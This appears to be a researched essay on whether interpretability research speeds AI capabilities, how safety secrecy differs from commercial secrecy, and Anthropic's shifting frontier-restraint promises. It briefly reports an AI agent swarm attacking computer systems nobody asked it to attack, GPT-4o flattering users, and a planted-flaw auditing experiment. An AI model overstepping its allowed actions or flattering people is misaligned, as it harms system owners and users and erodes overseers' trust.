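On its own, H3 closed almost 90% of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer, which is good evidence that the induction-heads work had identified a real weakness. But once both designs had two attention layers, H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* made news because its hybrid model beat the transformer, but a hybrid built on Gated State Spaces could also beat it.

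The team scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters, where it beat transformers on most tasks in a standard set of language tests and generated text 2.4 times as fast. Some of this success had nothing to do with interpretability. The team wrote FlashConv, an algorithm that made better use of computer chips, and described it as critical for reaching that size. H3's structure also drew partly on linear attention, an older approximation of attention that needs less computation.

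Chan thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. He knew of earlier papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but he knew of no such advance that had lasted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs based on human insight. Attention is a major exception, and Chan named a few others. He also warned against taking too much comfort from this record, because so few advances last that each failure is weak evidence, and one lasting success could have a very large effect.

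### From H3 to Kimi K3

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted in 2023 that architectures like H3 were unlikely to become the state of the art. H3 itself did not, but later designs that borrowed from it did much better.

Mamba, released later that year, combined H3's design with a standard part of the transformer. Its designers used the induction-heads task to identify another weakness in earlier state space models, which treated every token the same way and so could not retain information selectively. In Mamba, the current token determines what the model keeps and what it discards. According to the *Mamba* paper, a version with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

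The next step was Gated DeltaNet, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) presented as an improvement on Mamba's successor, Mamba2. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026), a paper on chip design, explains that it combines Mamba2's control over forgetting with the "delta rule", a way to correct a memory instead of adding to it blindly. In simplified form:

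correction = learning rate × (new value − value the memory returns now)

If the memory returns 3 for a key whose correct value is 5, and the learning rate is 0.5, the model adds 1, so the memory will return 4 next time.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, refined this into Kimi Delta Attention, which can forget different parts of its memory at different speeds. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that mixes it with full attention. With identical training, the mixture beat full attention on every task tested. It also used up to 75% less memory for earlier text and generated new text up to six times as fast when the earlier text was a million tokens long.

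Moonshot then built a far larger model, Kimi K3, on the same plan and released its weights in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention out of 93, and Moonshot kept all 69 in K3.1 Pro that November. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot said K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but credited the gain to several other changes as well as Kimi Delta Attention.

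This is the best public evidence that interpretability contributed to a leading model, but the contribution is easy to exaggerate. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), a detailed technical account, traces Kimi Delta Attention back through Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet to linear attention. It attributes the control over forgetting to a much older type of network and doesn't mention H3 or induction heads. Kimi Delta Attention also applies a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. H3's shift is similar, but Mamba's designers regarded that shift as a standard component under another name, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Moonshot got the convolution from H3.

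Someone would probably have built a model like K3 without the induction-heads paper, since linear attention and the delta rule developed separately. The paper may have helped designers build such a model sooner by giving them a clear target and a test that takes little compute, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

### Other evidence since 2023

Potts lists more cases in which interpretability improved models. The discovery of induction heads also helped the designers of BASED, another efficient language model. Work on "register tokens", extra tokens that carry no part of the image, improved transformers for vision. He also says that careful analysis of how transformers represent word order made today's very long inputs possible.

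That last example depends on a broad definition of interpretability, since Potts includes informal study of how networks behave. It also supports Chan's point that few advances last. Kimi K3 has no separate representation of word order, because Kimi Delta Attention tracks it well enough.

Newer evidence on Casper's claim that interpretable models perform worse is mixed. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey published in January 2026, found that they typically still did on large, complex tasks. In August, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) challenged the claim with Steerling-8B, a model that the startup Guide Labs trained to be understandable from the start. Users can trace any group of tokens it generates to parts of the input, human concepts and training data. The team reported that it competes with open models trained with 2 to 16 times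 as much computing power.

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan could not find an attempt to make a network more interpretable that also made it more capable. Steerling-8B would be one if its interpretable design caused that efficiency, but a comparison with other developers' models can't show this, because their data and training methods differ too. The comparison is better evidence that a model can be interpretable without performing much worse. This is good for safety, since companies are more likely to adopt an interpretable model if it performs well, but it also weakens Casper's argument that such work is safe to publish because it makes models worse.

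Progress on superposition took the less worrying of the two forms that Hobbhahn and Chan described. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei says that Anthropic and others used an existing signal-processing technique to separate overlapping concepts. Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts this way in one version of Claude. He doesn't report that this made transformers cheaper to run.

### Whether leading groups hold work back

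Amodei wants many more people to work on interpretability, including academics and rival companies, because he sees a race between understanding AI and making it more powerful. His essay doesn't discuss the danger that published findings will speed up AI capabilities. Anthropic has continued to publish prominent interpretability research, so its practice is closer to Nanda's position than to Soares's.

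Tan (2026) nevertheless suspected, in a May LessWrong post, that AI companies have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science they can never publish because it reveals too much about how they train models. His only evidence was that a recent Anthropic post about shaping Claude's motivations gave few details. If he is right, this secrecy is unlike what Soares proposed, because researchers at other organizations can't see the results and the companies can still use them to advance capabilities. There appears to be no public sign that anyone has set up Soares's network, although a successful one might not be publicized.

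### Which predictions fared better

The prediction that publishing would do little immediate harm has held up well so far. Three years of open work have not produced a clear case in which detailed knowledge of a network's mechanisms transformed frontier training. The prediction that H3's type of architecture would not reach the state of the art has held up less well, at least for open-weight models. K3 also weakens Chan's observation that no such advance had survived scaling, though how much depends on how much of K3's design is credited to research on induction heads.

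Hobbhahn, Chan and Nanda all expected interpretability's value for safety and for capabilities to rise together, and by 2025 both were still modest. Potts could not name a clear success for safety. When an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behavior. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in finding the cause or fixing it. Amodei describes a more encouraging experiment at Anthropic, where one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools.

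Soares's prediction is unresolved, because interpretability research has not made AI safe or clearly produced the serious capability gains he expected first. His plan also requires researchers to notice when they are getting close to such gains. More than four years passed between the induction-heads paper and Kimi K3, so researchers who wait for proof that their insights matter to frontier models will have published those insights long before they have it.

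## Telling safety secrecy from commercial secrecy

MIRI had no product to protect when it stopped publishing most of its research. But when a company that sells AI models withholds a result, outsiders have to work out whether it is protecting the public, its market position or both.

A company keeps a result secret for safety when it withholds it because publishing could harm people outside the company. The secrecy is commercial when the company withholds the result because it expects to lose money if publishing helps rivals, invites lawsuits or makes its products look bad. A company can have both kinds of reason, and each is sufficient if the company would withhold the result without the other. Its safety reasons are sufficient if it would do so even with no business to protect, and its commercial reasons are sufficient if it would do so even if the result were harmless.

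A company that keeps something secret for safety reasons may fear misuse, in which somebody uses a model or a finding to hurt people, or it may fear that a finding would help other developers build dangerous AI sooner. AI safety organizations use "infohazard" in a narrow sense that covers only the risk of faster development.

### Five signs

Outsiders can't observe a motive, but they can often observe how a company goes about keeping a secret:

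| Sign | Suggests safety | Suggests commerce |
|---|---|---|
| What the company withholds | The details that could cause harm | Anything that would help a rival or embarrass the company |
| From whom | People likely to misuse it or race ahead with it | Everyone outside, including safety researchers |
| For how long | Until a particular danger has passed | Until the company has used its head start |
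| Whether rivals with good safeguards may see it | Yes, under an agreement | No |
| Whether the company gives up revenue | It delays or restricts a product | It sells the product and hides how it works |

The sign about revenue is probably the best of these because it is expensive to fake. The sign about rivals works well when the concern is misuse, since a careful rival may need to know about an attack to defend against it. It works less well when the concern is faster AI development, because even a careful rival could use a better training method to build a stronger model. A company that worries a method will speed up AI development should also hesitate to use the method itself, which costs money.

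### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually coherent text. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said this was because people might use the model to generate deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI released two larger versions, in May and August, and the full model in November.

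Most of the signs suggest a safety motive. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that four universities and research centers could study the larger GPT-2 models before the public got them. One examined how extremists might use GPT-2, and another tested whether people found its writing credible. OpenAI used their findings to decide when to release more. People rated the full model's credibility 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest model's 6.72, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI didn't yet sell access to language models, so the revenue sign is little help here.

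Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, an accusation that a former intern discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). Calling a model too dangerous to release does make it sound impressive, and it can also attract people who want to misuse it. Solaiman and colleagues found discussion of misuse on public forums and attributed it to the media attention that followed the announcement, a small example of Bostrom's attention hazard. But a wish for publicity doesn't explain why OpenAI spent nine months negotiating with research partners and studying the risks.

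The staged release of GPT-2 did little to slow AI development, and OpenAI didn't present that as its aim. The paper described the method, and OpenAI announced the model as a direct scale-up of an earlier one, with more than ten times the parameters and data. A competent developer could learn the most important lesson, that scaling up worked, without seeing the withheld code.

### The GPT-4 report

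By March 2023, OpenAI had a popular product and many competitors. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, training method and data collection, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". These details would be much more useful for building a similar model than for misusing GPT-4. OpenAI could therefore have withheld them to avoid speeding up AI development, to protect its business, or both.

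OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said at the time that the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become an important reason as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*). Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name*, quotes him telling another outlet that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Such direct evidence of a motive is rare, and there is little reason to doubt it, since the safety explanation would have sounded better.

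The other evidence supports his view. OpenAI set no date for releasing the details and made no arrangement to share them with careful rivals. It did plan to share more with some third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Meanwhile, it sold GPT-4 to subscribers and businesses from launch. OpenAI may also have had a legal motive. Schmidt (2023) pointed out in *Calling it shut on OpenAI* that people whose work was in the training data would find it harder to sue if they couldn't see what the data contained.

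In the same report, OpenAI used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that releasing GPT-4 would encourage racing, weaken safety standards and shorten AI timelines. This was one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch, a delay that presumably cost it some revenue. It also hired expert forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration. OpenAI launched without this further delay. It may have had good reasons, and it described its forecasting as experimental, but it rejected a precaution that would have cost it sales while adopting secrecy, which also protected its business.

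OpenAI's analysts expected GPT-4's international effect to come mainly through greater demand for competing products in other countries. Hiding the method also did nothing to prevent this, because anyone could see how good GPT-4 was, and that gave other companies a reason to build their own.

### Google DeepMind's publication review

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals and some papers had to wait six months.

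DeepMind's choice of which papers to withhold is the best evidence of a commercial motive. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says DeepMind held back work that compared Google's models unfavorably with others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Delaying a paper about a rival's weaknesses could serve safety by giving the rival time to fix them. It is hard to think of a safety reason for hiding an unfavorable comparison, because it doesn't tell anyone how to build or misuse a model.

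A six-month wait also makes more sense as a head start than as a safety measure, unless someone expects the danger to pass by then. None of these accounts mentions an exception for careful rivals or any lost revenue. But they all rely on the same newspaper report, whose sources may have been unhappy with the company. According to Berkowitz, DeepMind responded that the changes helped researchers by giving them clarity early on.

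Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI systems, left DeepMind for Anthropic a month before the newspaper report. Carlini (2025), in *Career Update*, says that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that DeepMind's leaders didn't share his view that research on security flaws should be open by default. He gives no details of his complaints and doesn't say that the reasons were commercial. But secrecy about research in his field makes other companies' models less safe, so obstacles to publishing it are more worrying than a delay to a paper on faster training.

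### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

This is much like the procedure a safety organization might use for an infohazard, with a small group who know the secret and a few trusted outsiders. But the restrictions here are meant to prevent misuse rather than to slow AI progress. Someone who knows how to break an encryption scheme can read private messages or steal money, but is no closer to building a more capable AI system.

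They also fit the signs of safety secrecy fairly well. Anthropic had published two other attacks in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on a proposed digital signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them could do little immediate harm, while the withheld attacks might do a lot. The need for secrecy should also shrink as people switch to newer cryptography that doesn't share the weaknesses. The two companies plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027, but they set no date for publishing.

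A company trying to slow AI development might have stopped improving the models that found the flaws, or kept quiet about what they could do. Anthropic and OpenAI instead defended continued testing, arguing that it gives defenders time to act and that adversaries could make similar discoveries. In their announcement, they also told every other developer that current AI methods can produce such results. This was hard to avoid, because people are unlikely to replace their cryptography quickly without being told why.

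### Does commercial secrecy slow AI anyway?

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's restrictions would hold back technological progress. People who fear rapid AI progress might welcome that. Secrecy keeps rivals from copying a training method, whatever the motive. A commercial motive may even be more dependable than concern for humanity, since a company doesn't need to be public-spirited to guard its profits. A forum commenter called OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 a good thing, partly because it might establish a norm of caution.

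The argument is strongest when companies would otherwise build on one another's work. Suppose two companies each discover a different technique that makes training 10% more efficient. If both publish, each can combine the techniques and become 21% more efficient instead of 10%. The best historical example is the transformer, which Google researchers published and OpenAI used for its GPT models. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current DeepMind researcher who couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

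But commercial secrecy doesn't slow the company that keeps the secret. The company can still use the technique, and if it is already ahead, the frontier advances as fast as the company does. Profits from its lead can also pay for bigger training runs. So the benefit depends on how much secrecy delays everyone else, and leaks and independent rediscovery both shorten that delay.

Information that a developer keeps private can still leak. In 2022, Stability AI gave the public access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but at first kept the model's weights private. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. Ideas leak more easily than weights because employees take them along when they change jobs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that developers increasingly keep algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons,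 but says that protecting these insights from theft is probably more neglected than protecting weights.

Other people also rediscover what a company hides. Within six months of the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. One replicator, Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, planned to release his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

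A more recent case combines both problems. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes a passage that lists competitive advantage among the reasons, alongside user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* recounts that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Whether the method leaked through the product, as the accusation implies, or DeepSeek worked it out independently, hiding the reasoning gained OpenAI very little time.

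In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assigns a rate to each way of getting a substitute for a withheld method and adds the rates together. If a rival would take two years on average to rediscover a method and two years on average to get it through a leak, and the two are independent, the rival will have it in one year on average. Withholding therefore mainly delays those who have no other way to get the method.

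Commey's own subject is the release of AI models that people could use for attack or defense. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. The chance of having a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*), so after one year it is 61% for attackers and 50% for defenders. Secrecy has then held back a larger share of defenders than of attackers. These rates are assumptions, and Commey stresses that release could still be worse than secrecy, for example because it helps many unskilled attackers who could not otherwise get the model.

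The same pattern probably applies to training methods. One analyst estimated that if OpenAI had published the code it used to train GPT-3, the volunteers at EleutherAI would have finished their version about two months sooner, but Meta would have saved only about two weeks. These rough figures suggest that commercial secrecy does least to slow large, well-funded rivals, which are the developers most likely to advance the frontier. It does more to slow academics and small groups, including those who study safety.

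### Losing outside scrutiny

Secrecy also makes a company's safety work harder to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reports that Google published a six-page card three weeks later, and that it had earlier promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Withholding test results doesn't keep a training method from rivals, so a company can't justify it as a way to slow AI.

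Scrutiny could become harder still if companies stop releasing their best models. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected a public release. Those who expected internal use tended to worry about losing oversight. The sample is small, but the concern is reasonable because these are the models most likely to speed up AI development.

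Companies could protect their methods and still publish their safety evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares them to drug companies, which don't publish how they synthesize a drug but do publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Carlini similarly believed that Anthropic would publish safety research but not its work on training the best models. Companies often warn that more openness would discourage innovation. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that software companies said the same about computer security, but transparency there has grown without apparently crippling the industry.

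The division is harder to apply when the safety method is also a training method. A company could publish how often its model deceives testers without helping anyone build a more capable model. But outsiders can't judge why a technique like RLHF made the model more honest unless the company explains the technique, which rivals could then use to make their own products more capable.

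## Promises not to push the frontier

A company can hide how it trains its models and still speed up its rivals by releasing a model that is better than theirs, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Some people in AI safety therefore want companies to promise frontier restraint, which can take several forms:

- Training: the company doesn't build a model stronger than the best existing one.
- Release: the company may build such a model, but customers and the public can't use it.
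- Publicity: the company doesn't demonstrate or advertise abilities that no model has shown before.
- Methods: the company doesn't publish the techniques behind its best models.

One reader of Anthropic's 2023 strategy ranked a company's options by how much they speed up AI. From least to most, the options were building nothing, building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it, and releasing it with a lot of publicity. The ranking depends on unreleased models having little effect, which was roughly true in 2023. But companies now use their newest models for AI research, so a company could release nothing and still advance quickly. It now also matters whether a company refrains from using a model to build its successor.

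A company can keep one of these promises and break another. Anthropic trained a strong chatbot in 2022 and didn't release it, so it showed restraint about release but not about training.

It also matters whether a promise refers to the best public model or the best model anywhere. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its March 2023 launch, so by late 2022 the strongest model was probably unavailable to the public. A company that released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 at that point would have advanced the public frontier but not the overall one.

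### What Anthropic wrote in 2023

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Many people in AI safety hoped that the new company would avoid racing.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the main written evidence of its intentions. It says Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and tries to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It also explains that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.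 The page still said this in July 2026.

None of these statements is a promise to stay behind other companies. "Generally" allows exceptions, "thoughtful" rules out very little, and the passage about Claude describes a past decision. Calling the gap "smaller" even suggests that Claude was still somewhat ahead of the public frontier when Anthropic began deploying it, and at least one reader understood it that way.

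The restriction on methods also depends on how Anthropic classifies its research. It counts work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research. It puts RLHF and Constitutional AI (training a model with AI feedback based on written principles) in a separate category, "alignment capabilities". Anthropic acknowledged that these techniques are often economically valuable, but did not say it would withhold them.

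Holding Claude back was nevertheless a sacrifice for Anthropic, which could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT and would probably have attracted a lot of attention and investment. It is less clear how much the delay slowed the AI race, since one commenter saw a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because its staff had heard about Claude.

### Why a safety company would build frontier models

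Anthropic argued that it couldn't do the most important safety research on weak models. Large models can behave differently from small ones, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable ways, and the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Methods such as debate work only with capable models. Researchers also have to learn how well safety methods work as models grow, and if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models may produce convincing evidence of the danger.

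Anthropic accepted that it faced a difficult tradeoff. It wanted to avoid speeding up dangerous technology, but thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

A critic replied in 2023 that if larger models keep surprising their developers, the developers should stop and work out why. For example, models had gone from almost never adding three-digit numbers correctly to doing so about 80% of the time after a slight increase in size. The critic wanted Anthropic to show it could predict harmless jumps like this one before building models that might make dangerous ones. An Anthropic employee had said that staff, on average, gave roughly equal weight to three scenarios, one of which was that making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible. In that scenario, faster progress does little good beyond providing an earlier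 warning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still defended the original choice. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he described the models of 2026 as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. If so, safety researchers need a stronger model much less than in 2023, and the argument from research supports staying at the present level for a while.

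Even in 2023, the argument supported training frontier models but not necessarily releasing or advertising them. In practice, training is hard to separate from release and advertising, because it is very expensive and the customers or investors who pay for it prefer the company with the best models.

Amodei's later argument does support being in the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract talented people and other companies copy those practices to compete. Amodei said this works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others, and admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

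Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that Anthropic is drawing other companies into both the race to improve safety and the race to superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low, and because a company can influence others from second place. Amodei's main example, in which he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, gives some support to the second reason. It depends on Anthropic being known for those practices, which it could be with the second-best model, although some recruits surely come because they want to work on the best one.

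### The Claude 3 dispute

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Its announcement said that the largest version, Opus, was "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and beat its peers on most common tests. It also said that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI toward good outcomes. Some people in AI safety were dismayed, because they believed Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier.

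*Anthropic release Claude 3*, an online discussion that began with the announcement, opens with a disagreement about whether the model had advanced the frontier. Anthropic had mostly compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on every benchmark where both had scores, and led by 31.0 to 27.3 on a participant's set of 267 word puzzles. Opus may have been ahead on the science test GPQA, but nobody had a score for GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic's announcement mentioned GPT-4 Turbo's higher scores only in a footnote.

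One critic argued that the announcement was misleading either way. If Opus didn't outperform its peers, Anthropic shouldn't have said it did, and if it did, Anthropic had pushed the frontier after letting people think it wouldn't. The release itself was fairly restrained, since on the benchmarks Opus gave the public little that GPT-4 Turbo didn't already offer. But the publicity was unrestrained, and publicity alone can make rivals hurry.

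The participants also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. The evidence came from public statements, private conversations and a leaked presentation to investors:

| Evidence | Audience | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| *Core views on AI safety*, 2023 | Public | Generally not publish capabilities research |
| Podcast interview with Amodei | Public | Not race ahead or build up hype, but work on models fairly close to the state of the art |
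| Gwern's account of a talk with Amodei in October 2022 | Private | Train models at or beyond the frontier, but release only second-best ones |
| Dustin Moskovitz's account of what Amodei told him | Private | Not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" |
| Evan Hubinger's impression before he joined Anthropic in 2023 | Private | Think carefully about releases, and advance capabilities for the sake of safety |
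| Leaked pitch to investors | Private | Compete in a race where the best models of 2025–26 put their makers out of reach |

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic, and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, both said that Anthropic would not launch a model well ahead of everyone else's. Gwern added that Claude 1 and Claude 2 fit this policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4. Hubinger, who had earlier worked at MIRI, never thought that Anthropic had ruled out advancing the state of the art. He later called the affair an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it.

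Amodei probably said something close to what Gwern and Moskovitz remember, because two people are unlikely to invent such similar terms. But that doesn't make it a binding commitment. Nobody has produced a written version, and neither Gwern nor Moskovitz says how long the policy would last or what would end it. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post about a later model, accepts Moskovitz's account but says this was "not a hard public commitment".

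The investor pitch seems to contradict these accounts, but Gwern pointed out that a company could hold an unbeatable lead with models it hadn't released. Its public models would only have to keep pace with its main competitor's, and new companies would give up because they knew it had better ones in reserve. Others doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that had promised never to sell a clearly better product. Gwern replied that OpenAI had raised even more while telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

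Some people defended the release without relying on the benchmarks. One argued that competition makes AI less profitable and so less attractive to investors. For example, investors might give OpenAI $30 billion if it had the only leading model, but give OpenAI and Anthropic $10 billion each if they expected a price war. This is possible, but the defender offered no evidence that total investment would fall. Anthropic later raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, so competition has done little to stop the leading companies from raising money.

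Another defense was that people should have known better, because no company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars in investment would keep such a promise for long. That prediction may well be right, but it doesn't excuse a company that let people believe the promise, particularly if the belief helped it recruit staff and raise money. In an informal poll, most respondents didn't think the release had increased the danger from AI, but one of Anthropic's critics pointed out that a company can break its word without increasing risk.

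Anthropic could have settled much of this with a public statement, but *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* expresses disappointment that the company had not clarified its commitments. One person later said that Anthropic, when asked directly, told them it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it. If this account is accurate, Anthropic itself rejected the defense that Claude 3 had only caught up.

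One small practical effect of the dispute was that Gwern, when asked whether he would go on sharing ideas with Anthropic, said he would probably stop for a while. More people also became suspicious of the company's other assurances, since even the innocent explanation meant that an early investor had misunderstood a central part of its safety plan.

### A promise to pause

Hubinger said that Anthropic's strategy had become clearer since September 2023, when the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set AI Safety Levels, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, said its central pledge was that Anthropic would stop building models if it believed their capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them.

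A pledge to pause depends on a model's safeguards, while a promise to stay behind depends on how capable rivals' models are. If Anthropic finished a model that was far better than any rival's and had excellent safeguards, the pledge to pause would allow its release but the promise to stay behind would not. If a rival had already released a stronger model and Anthropic's had poor safeguards, only the promise to stay behind would allow the release. Under the policy, Anthropic was explicitly not supposed to excuse a model's risk on the grounds that another company's language model was just as bad.

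The pledge to pause gave better protection against misuse or loss of control of Anthropic's own models. It did little to prevent racing, because a well-guarded model can still prompt other companies to move faster. Some people who had expected Anthropic to stay behind read the policy as an extra safeguard and didn't notice that it allowed Anthropic to lead. One of them complained that if Anthropic had changed its position, it should have said so and explained why.

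Anthropic then weakened the policy several times. In the 2023 version, it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, but critics found that it left this promise out of later versions without announcing the change. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it stopped requiring protection against model theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model.

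In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause, which applied regardless of what other companies did. The press linked the change to growing competition. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She thought the company's policies had always paid too little attention to the harm that existing chatbots cause.

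Nine months later, Amodei gave his own reasons for opposing a pause, though he was writing about AI development in general, not the February change. He called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This keeps a pause possible but leaves the decision to the company's judgment, with no test that would trigger one.

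### A new record and a public break

By September 2026, Amodei had become convinced that the industry needed to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

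Critics found it hard to trust this message from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to go public and was reportedly telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market.

On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. The research group Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, up from the 169 of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Anthropic was now openly advancing the public frontier, but if it had withheld Fable 5.2, another company would have reached about the same level within days. This supports Amodei's view that one company can't slow AI much by itself. A leader that waits delays the frontier by at most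 the length of its lead, unless its rivals also slow down.

The next day, the Center for AI Safety joined a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures in publishing the MisAnthropic Statement. According to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the statement alleges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center organized the statement and also criticized Anthropic for dropping its commitments to pause and for lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

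The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. People who oppose any slowdown are unlikely to have signed because Anthropic broke a promise to go slowly, so the number and fame of the signers are little evidence for that charge. The involvement of the Center for AI Safety is stronger evidence, since its director, Hendrycks, has long argued that safety research should not speed up AI. The statement's main charge is that Anthropic is racing toward something it says is dangerous. That would be a problem even if Anthropic had never promised to stay behind, so the statement doesn't depend on the disputed promise to Moskovitz.

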